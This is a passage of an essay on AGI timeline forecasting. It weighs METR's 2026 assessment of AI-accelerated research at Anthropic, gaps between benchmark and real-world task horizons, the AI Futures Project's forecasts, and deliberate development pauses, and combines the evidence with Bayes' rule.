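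More code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view rather than METR's, concludes from several economic models that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that code is still as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

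Researchers' own impressions are worse evidence. In Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, with good reason. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers thought the tools had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when the tools were allowed. Those tools are now old, and the result isn't evidence of whether today's tools help, but it shows how wrong people can be about their own speed.

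### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important evidence comes from METR's outside investigation of Anthropic, which ran from August to October 2026. METR examined internal test scores, training records and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main findings at length. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

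The estimate depends on which models one includes and what one compares them with. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) give some of the alternatives. Another comes from Toby Ord, whose work on the Lindy effect appeared earlier, by way of Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace | Reported by |
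|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, with unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Mowshowitz |
| The earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 | Infobae |
| The index with other companies' models included | 1.4 | Lorica |
| Ord's reading, which treats Mythos as a one-off jump | 1.4 | Rodriguez |
| The full range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Lorica |

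Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such a run usually brings a single jump in ability that the next model won't repeat. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, which would explain why the speed-up looks smaller when METR includes the rivals' models. The modest rise in OpenAI's own index, from 14 points a year to 16.4, fits that explanation. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration.

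METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. A hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doesn't think either could have sustained it for so long. The timing also fits AI as the cause, since progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Another economist, Karthik Tadepalli, tested METR's result against public data expecting to undermine it, but ended up convinced.

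Outsiders can't settle this because they haven't seen the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) worry that it depends on the companies for access. Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, finds the evidence alarming but agrees that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

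Anthropic's safety policy defines a doubling as a year that brings as much progress as two years would have at the old rate, with AI plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the change. In August the company reported a speed-up of less than two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

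On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this announcement on what it expected from future models, and that a day earlier it had judged that its newest released model didn't meet the threshold. The policy sensibly allows this because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them. But the announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and the public can't see what it is based on.

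If the speed-up keeps growing, Rodriguez writes, two years' worth of progress could take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. If the halving never stopped, all the steps would fit within two years of the start of the first. That is absurd, as Bess found with Kurzweil's law, so the halving must stop at some point. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

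### Nine minutes at Google

Naam thinks the benchmark charts badly exaggerate what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google have published AI's success rates on real research tasks from their own companies. From these he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Estimates from the benchmark trend are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

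Some of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might do the same work up to ten times faster. Even the full 33-fold gap, if it stayed the same size, would mean a delay of only about a year and a half, since it equals about five doublings at 3.6 months each.

But Naam argues that the gap is growing. At 80% success, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If that continues, benchmark results will become a worse guide to useful research ability, and a fixed correction won't be enough to make the forecasts accurate.

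The published percentages give some reason to doubt this. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of two- to four-hour tasks in March and at 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks by the autumn. At those lower success rates, the manageable length more than doubled in seven or eight months. That is at least roughly as fast as METR's long-term trend, though it could be much slower than the recent one. The 80% figure is also sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length, and four months of such data are weak evidence either way. But Naam is measuring the work that would have to speed up for AI to improve itself, so forecasters who rely on benchmarks need to answer his argument.

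### The AI Futures Project's autumn forecast

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times this year. Its April update moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a system that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the forecasters had become uneasy about relying on time horizons and preferred to use *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, though their dates hardly changed. They measure how fast the uplift minus one is doubling and extrapolate until it reaches the level of an automated coder.

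METR's assessment led to the November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress much. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues start from METR's doubling and its guess that AI causes about 80% of it. They put the speed-up due to AI alone at about 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). On that basis, they find that reality is five months *ahead* of their *AI 2027* scenario. They published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, but they think it very unlikely that these affect the main conclusions.

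The forecast is therefore sensitive to the disputed numbers. If Ord is right and the total speed-up is 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.3 for AI's part. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, before METR's report persuaded him that he had been seriously wrong. On Ord's reading there would be little left to be surprised about. (Greenblatt might answer that METR's conclusion rests more on the evidence Anthropic redacted than on the test scores that Ord reinterprets.)

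### Missing ideas

Fast progress on measured tasks could continue for years without leading to AGI. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies the step from "AI keeps succeeding at new tasks" to "AI will soon succeed at truly novel ones".

He thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search that tested whole organisms over whole lifetimes, and people have discovered only a few. He considers current systems weak evidence that we have the rest. They do poorly on truly creative tasks and need far more data than a child does. A person with all of a language model's knowledge could do much that the model can't. Children mostly work out the concept of a chair for themselves and later learn the word for it, whereas language models get their concepts from us.

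Abram Demski, who put the chance of self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50%, replied that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right at the human level. Benson-Tilsen made the good point, which Demski accepted, that models learn from human writing, so one would expect them to stall at the human level.

Demski's better argument is that companies have already raised this limit twice. A model that only imitates text can't be expected to do better than the people who wrote it. From 2022 companies also trained models on human ratings of their answers, and people can recognise a better answer than they can write. From 2024 they trained models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which needs no human examples. He expects more such changes. He also argues that AI doesn't have to match people at everything, because AI that is good enough at research could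 help to find the missing ideas.

Their exchange is already somewhat dated. Demski reported at the time that models' proofs of new theorems usually contained a hidden basic logical error, but Rodriguez mentions that AI has since helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. That weakens the complaint about novelty, at least in fields where a computer can check the result. The complaint about data is harder to dismiss. When OpenAI asked its researchers where the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra came from, they mostly credited people. Those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of the main ideas, although one specialist in the early stage said an agent had suggested important ones. So Benson-Tilsen's question remains open for AI research, the field that matters most to Demski's reply.

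### Computation, power and pauses

METR's finding that computation didn't cause the acceleration means only that computation did not start growing *faster*. Progress may still depend on computation growing as fast as before, and as the count of computation showed, another decade at that rate would be enormously expensive. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so the shortage that Alexander expects around 2028 would not show up in a benchmark score from 2026.

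The cost of using AI for research is also rising steeply. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. Growth obviously won't continue at that monthly rate for another year, because it would bring the bill to nearly $800,000 a day for each researcher. The value of the feedback will depend on what researchers get for each extra dollar.

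Companies and governments may also slow down on purpose. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay makes little difference to a ten-year forecast.

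Amodei's proposal for legislation could matter much more. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model work on future models, and he wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If each of the ever-shorter steps in Rodriguez's example were a new model, ten steps would take two years without a wait and four and a half years with a 90-day wait after each. No step could then take less than three months, including the wait. The same rule would hardly affect a slow process.

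This would work only if the other companies also had to wait. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. A forecaster has to judge the politics separately, because neither the years since Dartmouth nor a benchmark trend contains information about it.

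### Putting the two kinds of evidence together

Bayes' rule updates a starting probability with new evidence. The forecaster expresses that probability as odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI arrives within ten years than if it doesn't.

Laplace's rule gives a 12.3% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, or odds of 10 to 71. If current evidence is ten times as probable when AGI is less than ten years away as when it is further away, the odds become 100 to 71, or 58%. Davidson's starting point gives 2.6%, or odds of 10 to 369, which the same evidence raises to 100 to 369, or 21%.

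The factor of ten is purely illustrative, and nobody has measured it. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 12.3% | Starting from 2.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the evidence is uninformative) | 12% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 30% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 58% | 21% |
| 30 | 81% | 45% |

The factor a forecaster chooses implies how likely today's evidence would be without AGI by 2036. Suppose that a world in which AGI arrives by 2036 had a 50% chance of producing week-long tasks, doublings every few months and AI that already helps with AI research. A factor of ten then means that a world without AGI by 2036 had a 5% chance of producing the same evidence. Someone who agrees with Benson-Tilsen will find 5% too low, because machines could do all of this and still lack the crucial ideas. Raising it to 17% lowers the factor to about three. A forecaster who thinks that such rapid progress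 would hardly ever stall short of AGI might say 1.7%, which raises the factor to about thirty.

Counting the same evidence more than once would inflate the factor. Time horizons, Epoch's index and Anthropic's index all draw on similar tests. If each seems to justify a factor of three, multiplying them gives 27, but if all three measure the same progress, the right factor is still about three. METR's redacted evidence might add something independent, but the public has to decide how far to trust METR's judgement of it.

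Some published forecasts imply much larger factors. Shlegeris, who applied the urn to AGI in 2020, now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 72 chance of AGI in 2027. To get from there to one in three, he must consider the evidence he has seen at least 35 times more likely if AGI is that close than if it isn't. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028 implies a factor of roughly 40 to 130 from the same starting point, and roughly 200 to 700 from Davidson's. Such factors aren't absurd, because a year in which AI takes over AI research should look very different from an ordinary one. But they require the forecaster to be nearly certain that the signs seen in 2026 wouldn't appear if AGI were further off, and the disputes over Mythos, redacted evidence and nine-minute tasks make it hard to be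 that certain.

By comparison, with a likelihood ratio of ten, counting from the transistor instead of Dartmouth lowers Laplace's 58% only to 56%.
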